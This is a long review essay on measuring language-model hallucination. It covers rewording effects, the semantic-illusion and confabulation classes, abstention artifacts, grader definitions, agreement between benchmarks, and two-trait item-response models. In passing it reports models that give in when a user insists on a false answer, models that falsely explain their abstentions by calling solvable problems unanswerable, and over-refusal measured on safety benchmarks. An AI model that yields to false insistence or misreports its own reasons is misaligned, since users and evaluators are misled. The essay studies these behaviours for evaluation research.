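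## Rewording the question or the grading instructions

In the open-rubric experiment, a sentence about scoring changed how often models answered, although the questions stayed the same. Smaller changes to a test can also change a hallucination rate, such as rewording the question, adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers, or giving the grader a different definition of a hallucination. A rate that depends heavily on these choices measures the test as well as the model.

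### Asking a failed question again

Sensitivity to wording can also be informative. If a model gets a question wrong but answers correctly when someone rephrases it, it probably had the fact all along. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this idea to divide hallucinations into types. They want the word to cover only wrong answers that express no doubt. When a model fails a question, they ask it again in wordings that mean the same and add no hints, then put the question in one of three classes:

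- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the correct answer at least once.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never gives the correct answer, but it abstains or expresses doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer every time and never expresses doubt.

The first name comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Confabulation is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory. The distinction between ignorance and misapplied knowledge is older than these labels. For example, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines cases where a model knows the answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

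Kim and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without search tools on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which the researchers combined with several instructions about the form of the answer and five settings for how randomly the model chooses words.

About ten paraphrases were enough to produce fairly stable labels. Their chance-corrected agreement with the labels from all 30 paraphrases was about 0.8, though some of that agreement is automatic because the ten were among the 30. The labels also varied less than the wording of the answers. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, while its responses were worded identically only 34% of the time.

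### An instruction that nearly emptied a category

Kim and colleagues labelled the failed questions under two schemes. The first used three instructions that asked only for a short answer. The second added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the share of failed questions in each class, with ten paraphrases.

| Class | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
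|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The models now expressed uncertainty in almost all the cases where they had confabulated. They may have been able to detect, to some extent, when they didn't know an answer, and only needed to be invited to say so.

The labeling rule also contributes to the change. A single "I don't know" in any of the tested conditions moves a question out of the confabulation class. A model might give the same confident false answer to the original question under both schemes, but the question would count as a hallucination only under the first. The drop from 36% to 4% therefore doesn't mean that the instruction prevented eight in nine of these false answers.

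Under the formal definition, a question is a semantic illusion if the model's original response was not correct but another wording of the question gets the correct answer. An original response of "I don't know" meets the first condition, so an honest abstention can be counted as a hallucination. The label applies to the question and may not match the model's original response.

### Accessible under which conditions?

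Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which wordings they tried. If the model answers a new wording correctly, a confabulation becomes a semantic illusion. The reverse can't happen, because a later failure doesn't cancel an earlier correct answer. They therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how much the model cannot access.

Lucky guesses can inflate the other class. Suppose a question asks for a month, and a model with no idea of the answer picks one at random each time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it names the right month at least once in ten further attempts is

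1 − (11/12)¹⁰ ≈ 58%.

A model that guesses at random among twelve possible answers has a 93% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. The question would then count as a semantic illusion, even though the model doesn't know the answer. The true effect is presumably much smaller, because real models tend to repeat their guesses and most questions have more than twelve possible answers. The researchers checked that the paraphrases made the correct answer no more likely than the original question did, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. The typical semantic illusion was also weak, with Gemma answering correctly on only 17% of the wordings at the median and Llama on 13%.

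*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a fact as known only if the model answers four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction, and gets each one right in most of its attempts. A model that succeeds on one wording in ten would fail this test, although the first standard would count its knowledge as accessible. The paper also tests whether the model has stored the fact at all, by giving it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without extended reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33% of them.

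By reasoning, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not state directly. The instructions in the rewording experiment asked for only the answer, and two of them ruled out any explanation. Some of the answers labeled as confabulations might therefore have been correct if the models had been free to reason first.

Two other experiments also make it risky to assume that a model confabulates because it lacks the knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer, perhaps "Mich" for Michio Sugeno, and let the model continue. Across 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The token is a clue, so such a recovery would not count as a semantic illusion. But the models also continued correct openings more confidently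 than equally likely wrong ones, which suggests that the clue does not fully explain the recoveries. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every wrong candidate.

A correct answer under a new prompt can mislead in the other direction. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training and, according to an automatic grader, wrongly afterwards. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers. But in 77% of the cases, the grader had rejected the response because its format or length did not match the key. Unless the grading allows for such differences, a question can look like a semantic illusion when only the form of the answer has changed.

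The labels therefore describe a model together with the test conditions. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of models that give in when a user insists on a false answer, calls a fact accessible only relative to a particular question, conversation history, way of running the model and grading rule.

### Which errors the methods corrected

If the classes have different causes, remedies should work better on some than on others. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some compare several answers to the same question, some examine the model's internal activity, and others supply outside information. The table shows averages for the seven that rely on uncertainty estimates. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that the method turned into right answers.

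| Result and labelling scheme | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Of all the classes, the methods most readily flagged expressed uncertainty, the only one that does not count as hallucination. A detector could therefore score well largely by finding questions on which the model will admit doubt anyway. The miss rates varied greatly from method to method, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the smaller differences between these rates mean little. The correction rates varied much less, and the gap between semantic illusions and confabulations is too large to dismiss.

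Only methods that supplied outside information corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they worked better on semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty signals, a model's stated doubt best identified expressed uncertainty, and signals from its internal activity best identified confabulations.

One objection is that the gap follows from the definition. A confabulation is defined as a question that no rewording fixes, so it's not surprising that other adjustments don't fix it either. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that involve no paraphrasing.

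This shows that the labels did not leak into the methods, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the labels still sort questions by how easily the correct answer comes out. Simply asking the question again in a randomly chosen wording from the set would correct the typical semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time and would never correct a confabulation. Some of the gap in the table would therefore appear even if the two classes had the same cause and differed only in degree. The result for outside information is stronger evidence, because the definition allows for a document to supply a missing fact. But confabulations may involve more obscure facts, for which useful documents are harder to find.

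In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the wording fixed and sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They call an error self-consistent if all the answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, separated ordinary errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUCs were 0.36 to 0.54, about what chance would give. The definition almost guarantees this result, since the answers don't differ in meaning. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, with AUCs falling from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86, which the definition alone does not explain.

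Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors were rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly. If this trend continues, checking for disagreement between answers will catch a smaller share of errors.

### What hallucination researchers measure

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

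In the audit's published list, 48 papers concluded that fixing the errors required new knowledge, at least in part, but 41 of them had not tested whether the errors persisted when the prompt changed. The test may not have been applicable to some of those 41. The audit's summary gives smaller numbers because it covers only the 31 papers that passed two earlier filters.

In a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model lacking the knowledge and misapplying it. They answered before seeing the proposed classes, so the proposal did not influence them, but 24 volunteers may not represent the field.

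### A stable average over unstable answers

The three classes don't distinguish varying wrong answers from consistent ones, a difference that matters in practice. Suppose a model answers ten wordings of one question with ten different wrong names, and ten wordings of another with the same wrong name. If it expresses no doubt, both cases are classed as confabulations, though the first looks like guessing and the second like a false belief. Ganesh and colleagues separate these cases, however, and note that some researchers reserve the word "confabulation" for the random kind.

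The multiple-choice tests put each question to a model with several prompts. A question counts as prompt-agnostic if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. The measure of instability, called ambiguity, is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produced different choices.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same across prompts even when many of its answers change. On Med-HALT, the medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of questions right whichever prompt it received, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but it changed its choice on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its choice on only 31%. On TruthfulQA, the largest model in each of the six families changed its choice on 17% to 23% of the questions.

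Like the confabulation rate, ambiguity depends on how many prompts the tester tries, since each new prompt can reveal another disagreement. The contrast between the two Llama models is still informative because both received the same prompts. It also shows that a published rate can be reliable as an average but poorly predict which answers will be wrong next time.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the average scores from four detection techniques differed between correct and incorrect answers, and between stable and unstable ones, on each of three benchmarks. At the 5% significance level, the scores distinguished stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but correct from incorrect answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, none of the four techniques distinguished correct from incorrect answers. The tests don't measure how large the differences are, and they cover only basic techniques.

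Search can make the instability worse. When the researchers added retrieved documents, accuracy improved, but some errors that had been the same under every prompt began to vary because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

### An extra option that produces abstentions

Changing the permitted answers can alter a hallucination rate even more than rewording the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave a set of statements and a conclusion to mark as true or false. The models then received the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. The table averages the three models' results, and the numbers of wrong answers are calculated from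 the other published figures.

| Per 100 problems | True or False | True, False or Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 59 |
| Wrong | 21 | 6 |
| Abstained | – | 35 |

Adding the word "Unknown" cut the error rate by more than two thirds, and the word's meaning hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

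Ling and colleagues conclude that many of these abstentions do not reflect real uncertainty. When they removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models got about 66% of the abandoned problems right. This result is modest, because guessing between true and false would get 50%. The models could have reached 66% by solving only about a third of the problems and guessing the rest. However, when asked why they had abstained, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the problem was unanswerable, although every problem could be answered.

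The extra "Unknown" option removed about 20 correct answers and 15 wrong ones per 100 problems, so whether it did harm depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The two versions tie at a penalty of about 1.35 points. At a penalty of 3, the models score much higher with the option.

The same "Unknown" option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, and its effect was weaker in larger Gemma 4 models. The models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so their choice depended at least partly on the question.

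These results apply only partly to the "I don't know" instruction in the rewording experiment. The models could solve many of the logic problems, but a question labelled as expressed uncertainty is one that the model never answered correctly in any tested condition. As far as the test showed, abstaining on it lost no correct answers. An abstention rate measured with one prompt format may not hold for another.

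### Changing the grader's definition

Changing the grading instructions can double the hallucination rate even if the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, the answer key says "Canberra", and a model replies "Canberra, founded in 1913". The date is right, but it isn't in the key. A grader told to check faithfulness to the key would mark the reply as a hallucination, while one told to check factual correctness would not.

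In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had three small models answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). One person judged all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second judged 300 of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81. Language models then graded the same answers under each definition. The rates below are calculated from the published error counts.

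| Grader and definition | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, factual correctness | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% |

With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations, including 144 that the human judge had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient with the same instructions. Both are strong models, so a better grader does not remove the need to define hallucination clearly.

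True but unrequested detail seems to explain much of the excess. After the researchers cut that detail from the answers, the share of acceptable answers that the faithfulness grading wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. In a separate check with GPT-5-mini, they varied the length and structure of the instructions separately from the definition, and only the definition made a detectable difference.

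The three models keep the same order in every row of the table, so the grader's definition might not matter to a reader who cares only about ranking. Automatic methods that compare words are less reliable for ranking. ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the key, gives hallucination rates of 28.0% for Mistral, 30.3% for Llama and 31.3% for Gemma, with the cutoff between acceptable and hallucinated answers tuned separately for each model. The differences are small, but they reverse the order from human grading, and a reader who saw only the ROUGE-L rates would have no reason to suspect that Mistral's answers were the worst of the three.

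This also affects research on detectors. Valjakka and colleagues list several studies that used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were hallucinations, some with a cutoff of 0.3 and others with 0.5. A detector's reported success therefore depends on labels that may partly reflect answer length. The human labels in Valjakka and colleagues' own study come mainly from one person and cover only short English questions, so the exact rates matter less than how much they change.

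### Do detectors rank alike across failure types?

If every hallucination had the same underlying cause, a technique that detects one kind well should tend to detect the others well. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check this by comparing 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four tasks. Three come from HalluLens: short questions, long answers and invented entities. The fourth, RAGTruth, contains summaries and other responses in which people marked every claim that the supplied text did not support.

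They ranked the measures by how well each separated good responses from bad, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts τ to the percentage of pairs of measures that two rankings put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different tasks | 0.09 to 0.13 | about 55% |
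| Different models, long answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Different models, short questions | 0.66 | 83% |
| Different models, supplied text | 0.34 | 67% |
| Different models, invented entities | 0.30 | 65% |

The ranking of uncertainty measures on one task barely predicts their ranking on another. This is evidence against a single signal of doubt that accompanies every hallucination, but the tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the type of failure, such as response length. When Llama 2 13B worked from a supplied text, its hallucination rate rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% for the longest fifth. Token count predicted its hallucinations better (AUC 0.75) than any of the uncertainty measures.

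Noise also lowers the agreement. Most measures were only slightly better than chance on the supplied-text task, and the ranking of measures with nearly equal scores is largely due to chance. Agreement on that task was modest even between models, so agreement with a different task was unlikely to be high. The study covers only three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, because RAGTruth's human labels apply to responses those models had already written.

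RAGTruth allows one comparison within a single task, because its labels distinguish claims that contradict the supplied text from claims that have no basis in it. The measures ranked very similarly for both types of claim. Either the two types of failure produce similar signs of uncertainty, or the task and the length of the response affect the rankings more than the type of failure does. An experiment that varied the type of failure while keeping the task and response length fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

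## Do hallucination tests rank models alike?

Different tests of factual recall rank models in much the same order. Tests of different kinds of failure agree less, and general ability could explain much of the agreement between them.

### Fifty-six benchmarks, one of them about truthfulness

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as knowledge, reasoning or refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks that were too easy to distinguish between the models, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on answer format rather than ability. One of the latter four required one-word answers, although 52 of its questions had two-word correct answers.

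They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Excluding summarisation, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than those with different labels, so the rankings did not distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label.

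For 37 benchmarks, individual answers allowed a finer comparison, made in pairs. ΔAUC is the gain in predicting hidden answers when each model has a separate trait for each benchmark in a pair instead of one trait for both. A value near zero means that one trait predicts the answers about as well as two.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
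| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains look small, probably because both versions also estimate how hard each question is, and that does much of the predicting.

TruthfulQA, the only test of truthfulness in the collection, behaves like another knowledge exam in the multiple-choice form that Desai and colleagues used. They labelled it a knowledge benchmark, alongside MMLU, OpenbookQA and the medical exam MedQA. These four make six pairs, three of which include TruthfulQA. Separate traits did better than a shared one by an average of 0.002 across all six pairs, so the average for the three with TruthfulQA can't be much above 0.004 unless separate traits did worse on the other pairs.

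The study provides little other evidence about hallucination. It scores summaries by how much wording they share with a reference summary, which doesn't measure faithfulness. It also counts refusals as wrong answers, which can distort scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused 666 of 1,000 questions about hazardous science and got no credit for them. The results give reason to suspect that a hallucination test may be measuring general knowledge, but they can't show whether hallucination tests agree with one another.

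### Refusing too often and too seldom

Separate traits helped most when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal. Models score well on a refusal benchmark by declining harmful requests, and on an over-refusal benchmark by helping with harmless requests that look harmful. The average rank correlation between the two kinds was −0.42, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

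A single trait, readiness to refuse, could produce this whole pattern. A model that refused everything would get full marks on refusal and none on over-refusal, and a model that refused nothing would do the opposite. The one-trait formula can't represent this, because in it a higher θ raises the chance of success on every question. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of their privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks. Still, −0.42 is well short of −1, partly because of noise and presumably also because some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

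HalluLens has the same structure, since models should answer its questions about real things and decline those about invented ones. Mistral Nemo seldom refused either kind of question and Llama 3.1 8B usually refused both, so the only difference between these two models could be how readily they answer. The parallel is loose, because a model declines a harmful request as a matter of policy but an obscure question because it lacks the answer.

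### Does the scoring format create agreement?

Two tests can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues examined what predicted the correlation between each pair of the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match with a key, or grading by a language model) and 0.138 for testing the same concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

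The second result is weaker than it looks because format and concept were almost the same variable in that comparison. Every benchmark graded by a language model was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark (SGBench-mcq) used another format. The attempt to separate format from concept therefore depends heavily on that one benchmark.

The bias benchmarks give better evidence, because several of them cover both gender and race. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for either one from two different benchmarks.

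Language models grade the answers in SimpleQA, HalluLens, AA-Omniscience and FACTS. If those graders share a weakness, such as leniency towards confident wording, the tests could rank models alike partly because of it.

### New questions of the same kind

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) checks whether rankings from published hallucination tests hold for questions no model has seen. Its software takes passages from Wikipedia, writes questions about them, and discards any question whose answer the passage doesn't support. Among the rest, it favours questions that some models get right and others get wrong. The score is the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the error rate, so an abstention counts as a success.

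The new ranking put 77.9% of 190 pairs of models in the same order as aiXamine, a leaderboard whose hallucination score draws on SimpleQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Chance would give 50%. The top four were the same in both rankings: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o.

That percentage depends on which models are in the comparison. There are 190 pairs among 20 models, but Deniz and colleagues publish scores for 24. These figures are calculated from the published scores:

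| Models compared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 83% |
| Without the three smallest Gemma 3 models | 78% |
| Only those ranked 5th to 20th on the fixed tests | 65% |

Including very weak models raises the agreement between rankings. For two models in the middle of the list, the fixed ranking was not much better than a coin toss at predicting which would do better on new questions.

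Most of the models' scores are also close together. In the main comparison of 14 models, 13 scored between 86% and 93%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 46%. In the full list, three models tied at 91.02%. Small differences like these can easily reverse on another set of questions, whatever the tests measure.

Agreement also varied among the three fixed tests. The last row of the next table compares separate runs of the question-writing software to show how consistently the new test ranks models. The percentages are calculated from Kendall's τ and ignore ties.

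| Compared with the new questions | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.695 | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 83% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.289 | 64% |
| aiXamine's overall hallucination score | 0.567 | 78% |
| Another run of the same software | 0.74 | 87% |

SimpleQA scores correlated with scores on the new test almost as strongly as the new test correlated with itself. This is good evidence that tests of short factual recall measure much the same thing, even when different people or programs write the questions. TruthfulQA's correlation with the new test was much weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Noise in the new questions can't explain the gap, since it affects the comparison with SimpleQA just as much.

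Deniz and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA measures something different from factual recall. This seems to conflict with the evidence that TruthfulQA behaves like a knowledge exam. The range of models tested may explain the conflict. The open models in the larger study had from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and across so wide a range almost any two tests of ability will produce similar rankings. Among models of more similar strength, a difference between knowing facts and avoiding popular misconceptions affects the ranking more.

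### When abstentions can be ignored

The models in *SSP-Bench* rarely abstained, declining 2.28% of the questions on average and at most 10.07% (Qwen3.5-4B). Deniz and colleagues ranked them by non-hallucination rate and by accuracy among attempts, and the two rankings were nearly identical (τ = 0.934).

The algebra explains why. If e is the error rate and a is the share of questions declined, the non-hallucination rate is 1 − e and accuracy among attempts is 1 − e/(1 − a). The difference between them is

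ea/(1 − a).

This is roughly the error rate multiplied by the abstention rate. With the average rates of 13.4% and 2.28%, it comes to 0.3 percentage points.

When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku was 27 points ahead of GPT-5 on non-hallucination rate (78% against 51%) but 2 points behind on accuracy on the questions each model attempted (42% against 44%).

Two measures can still rank models differently when abstention rates are low. Accuracy is 1 − e − a, which is lower than the non-hallucination rate by a. Calculated from the published figures, the τ between those two rankings is only about 0.62. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked third by non-hallucination rate but joint 15th by accuracy. It declined only 6.3% of the questions, but that was enough to lower its rank this far because so many models scored within a few points of each other.

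So abstentions matter little when the models' abstention rates differ by less than their scores do. Even an average abstention rate of 2% was enough to change how these models ranked by accuracy. A model's low abstention rate on one test also may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, declined most of the questions when Epoch AI gave it SimpleQA Verified.

### Several kinds of hallucination in one response

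A direct way to compare kinds of hallucination is to look for all of them in the same responses. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, in a benchmark called Whiteboard. The prompts ask for inventive work within limits, such as a story that respects a list of facts, a program that avoids certain techniques, or a hypothesis that cites the supplied evidence. Software scores each response for seven kinds of imagination and several kinds of hallucination, without using a language model as a judge.

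In one story prompt, a character named Otto can identify coins by their weight. A model wrote that he could also tell from the weight which market stall the coins came from. Whiteboard counted this as unsupported detail. Its other categories include citations that don't match the evidence, impossible physics, and false transfer, which means treating a feature of one side of an analogy as a fact about the other.

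The main analysis correlates each kind of imagination with each of nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all the statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative, meaning that models that were better at inventing within the limits tended to break them less often.

Tang and colleagues do not correlate the kinds of hallucination with each other, but their results put a limit on one such correlation. In one version of the scores, skill at analogies had a correlation of −0.72 with false transfer and 0.27 with unsupported detail. If two variables have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, the correlation between them can be no higher than

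r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

Here the limit is −0.19 + 0.67, or about 0.47, so false transfer and unsupported detail can't rank these 79 models very similarly. The limit is uncertain because the figure of 0.27 only just passed the checks, and Tang and colleagues regard it as a statistical artefact. If the true value were zero, the limit would rise to 0.69. The two measures could then share a substantial cause, but they still wouldn't be interchangeable.

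The measurements are also noisy. The overall hallucination score has a reliability coefficient of 0.765 for ranking models, which is roughly the correlation to expect between models' scores on two similar sets of 80 prompts. For comparing absolute scores, the coefficient is 0.663. The score for each kind of hallucination depends on only some of the prompts, so it is presumably less reliable. On five of the 16 imagination and hallucination scores analyzed, more than half of the responses had the lowest possible value, which also weakens correlations.

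Human ratings of the same responses partly confirmed the software's scores. Across models, the software's hallucination scores correlated at 0.63 with the ratings of a person whose judgements were not used to tune the software. But the overall link between imagination and hallucination was −0.41 in the software's scores and only −0.14 in the human ratings, where the interval included zero. The negative link may therefore be partly due to how the software defines imagination and hallucination.

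### Vectara and AA-Omniscience have too few models in common

Comparing the Vectara and AA-Omniscience leaderboards would be especially useful, because Vectara measures faithfulness to a document and AA-Omniscience measures recall and restraint. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts hallucination rates from both, with 15 models for Vectara (1.8% to 5.4%) and 26 for AA-Omniscience (22% to 94%). The two scales are not directly comparable, according to the report. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the models, but it can't be calculated from these charts because no model appears in both.

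Even if a few models appeared on both charts, the selection of models would be a problem. The Vectara chart shows only the 15 leading models, many of them small, while the AA-Omniscience chart includes many of the largest models available at the time. Comparing only models that did well on one test usually makes two tests seem less related than they are.

A comparison would also need matching model settings. AA-Omniscience's results include models at their highest reasoning settings, and changing only the reasoning setting can change a model's rate on Vectara's test. The documents used in Vectara's test matter as well. Stanford HAI describes them as CNN and Daily Mail articles, but the 3.3% it reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matches the rate on Vectara's newer, harder set of documents.

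### Agreement by type of failure

Other tests have enough models in common for a rough comparison. The table gives rank correlations from *SSP-Bench*, HalluLens and FACTS (Spearman's ρ, which is usually larger than Kendall's τ for the same data). All measures are scored in the same direction, so a positive value means that models that do better on one measure tend to do better on the other. The intervals are approximate. They treat the models as independent, but many come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is greater.

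| Tests compared | Models | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and new factual questions | 20 | 0.84 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| TriviaQA and new factual questions | 20 | 0.80 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| HalluLens short questions and invented things | 13 | 0.62 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| HalluLens short questions and long answers | 13 | 0.62 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| HalluLens long answers and invented things | 13 | 0.48 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
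| FACTS grounding and closed-book error rate | 15 | 0.42 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA and new factual questions | 20 | 0.41 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| FACTS grounding and closed-book accuracy | 15 | 0.28 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

The two highest correlations are between tests of the same type of failure, as expected if different types are at least partly separate. But the intervals overlap, and the pairs of tests also differ in their models, formats and graders.

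### Capability, noise and composites

General capability could produce all the moderate correlations in the table. If two tests each had a correlation of 0.8 with capability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. That is higher than any of the figures for different types of failure. Tests of different types of hallucination agree no better than benchmarks in general do, judging by the average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 in the studies that Kearns reviewed.

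Desai and colleagues didn't control for general capability, but they suggest doing so by removing the main factor shared by all the benchmarks and correlating what is left. The result of controlling for capability depends on how researchers measure it. When Tang and colleagues controlled for it, the overall correlation between imagination and hallucination shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. But for models without an outside rating, they based their measure of capability on the imagination scores themselves, so the adjustment may have removed part of what they wanted to study.

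Noise, by contrast, lowers the observed correlation between tests. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Two tests that measure exactly the same property, each with a reliability of 0.765, would therefore have an expected correlation of 0.765 rather than 1. Small samples also make real correlations harder to detect. Tang and colleagues calculate that a study of 79 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31. By a standard approximation, a study of 20 models has the same chance only if the correlation is about 0.6, and a study of 13 only if it is about 0.7. The low figures for FACTS and TruthfulQA are therefore weak evidence that those tests are unrelated.

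A hallucination rate can also reasonably be defended as a composite index whose parts need not agree, but this makes the choice of parts more important. *SSP-Bench* gives an example from safety testing. The aiXamine safety score combines seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. The average of the seven refusal tests predicted the ranking on new harmful requests fairly well (τ = 0.67), but the combined score didn't predict it at all (τ = −0.02). The Qwen 3.5 models refused 98% to 99% of the new requests, yet scored only about 42% on one of the two language tests.

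A hallucination index that combined errors on invented entities with false refusals of real questions could fail in the same way. A cautious model would make fewer of these errors but refuse more real questions, so it could get the same total as a model that behaves very differently. Correlations between whole tests can't show whether this has happened. To separate what a model knows from how readily it answers, evaluators need to examine its responses question by question and record abstentions and errors separately.

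## Item-response models with knowledge and willingness to answer

A language model can score badly on a knowledge test because it knows few of the answers or because it declines questions it could have answered. An item-response model with one trait can't distinguish these cases. A version with two traits, one for knowledge and one for willingness to answer, could in principle distinguish them, provided the test records abstentions separately from errors.

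### Attempting a question and getting it right

The two-trait version splits each response into two steps. Language model i first attempts question j or abstains. If it makes an attempt, the answer is then right or wrong:

P(attempt) = σ(ωᵢ − rⱼ)

P(correct, given an attempt) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

The function σ is the same as in the one-parameter model. Here θ is the model's knowledge and ω its willingness to answer. Each question has two difficulties: b is how hard it is to get right, and r is how strongly it discourages an attempt. Multiplying the two steps gives the chance of each outcome:

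P(correct) = σ(ω − r) × σ(θ − b)

P(incorrect) = σ(ω − r) × [1 − σ(θ − b)]

P(abstained) = 1 − σ(ω − r)

The table shows what happens on one question when either trait rises by one unit.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (ω − r = 1, θ − b = 0) | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| One unit more willingness | 44% | 44% | 12% |
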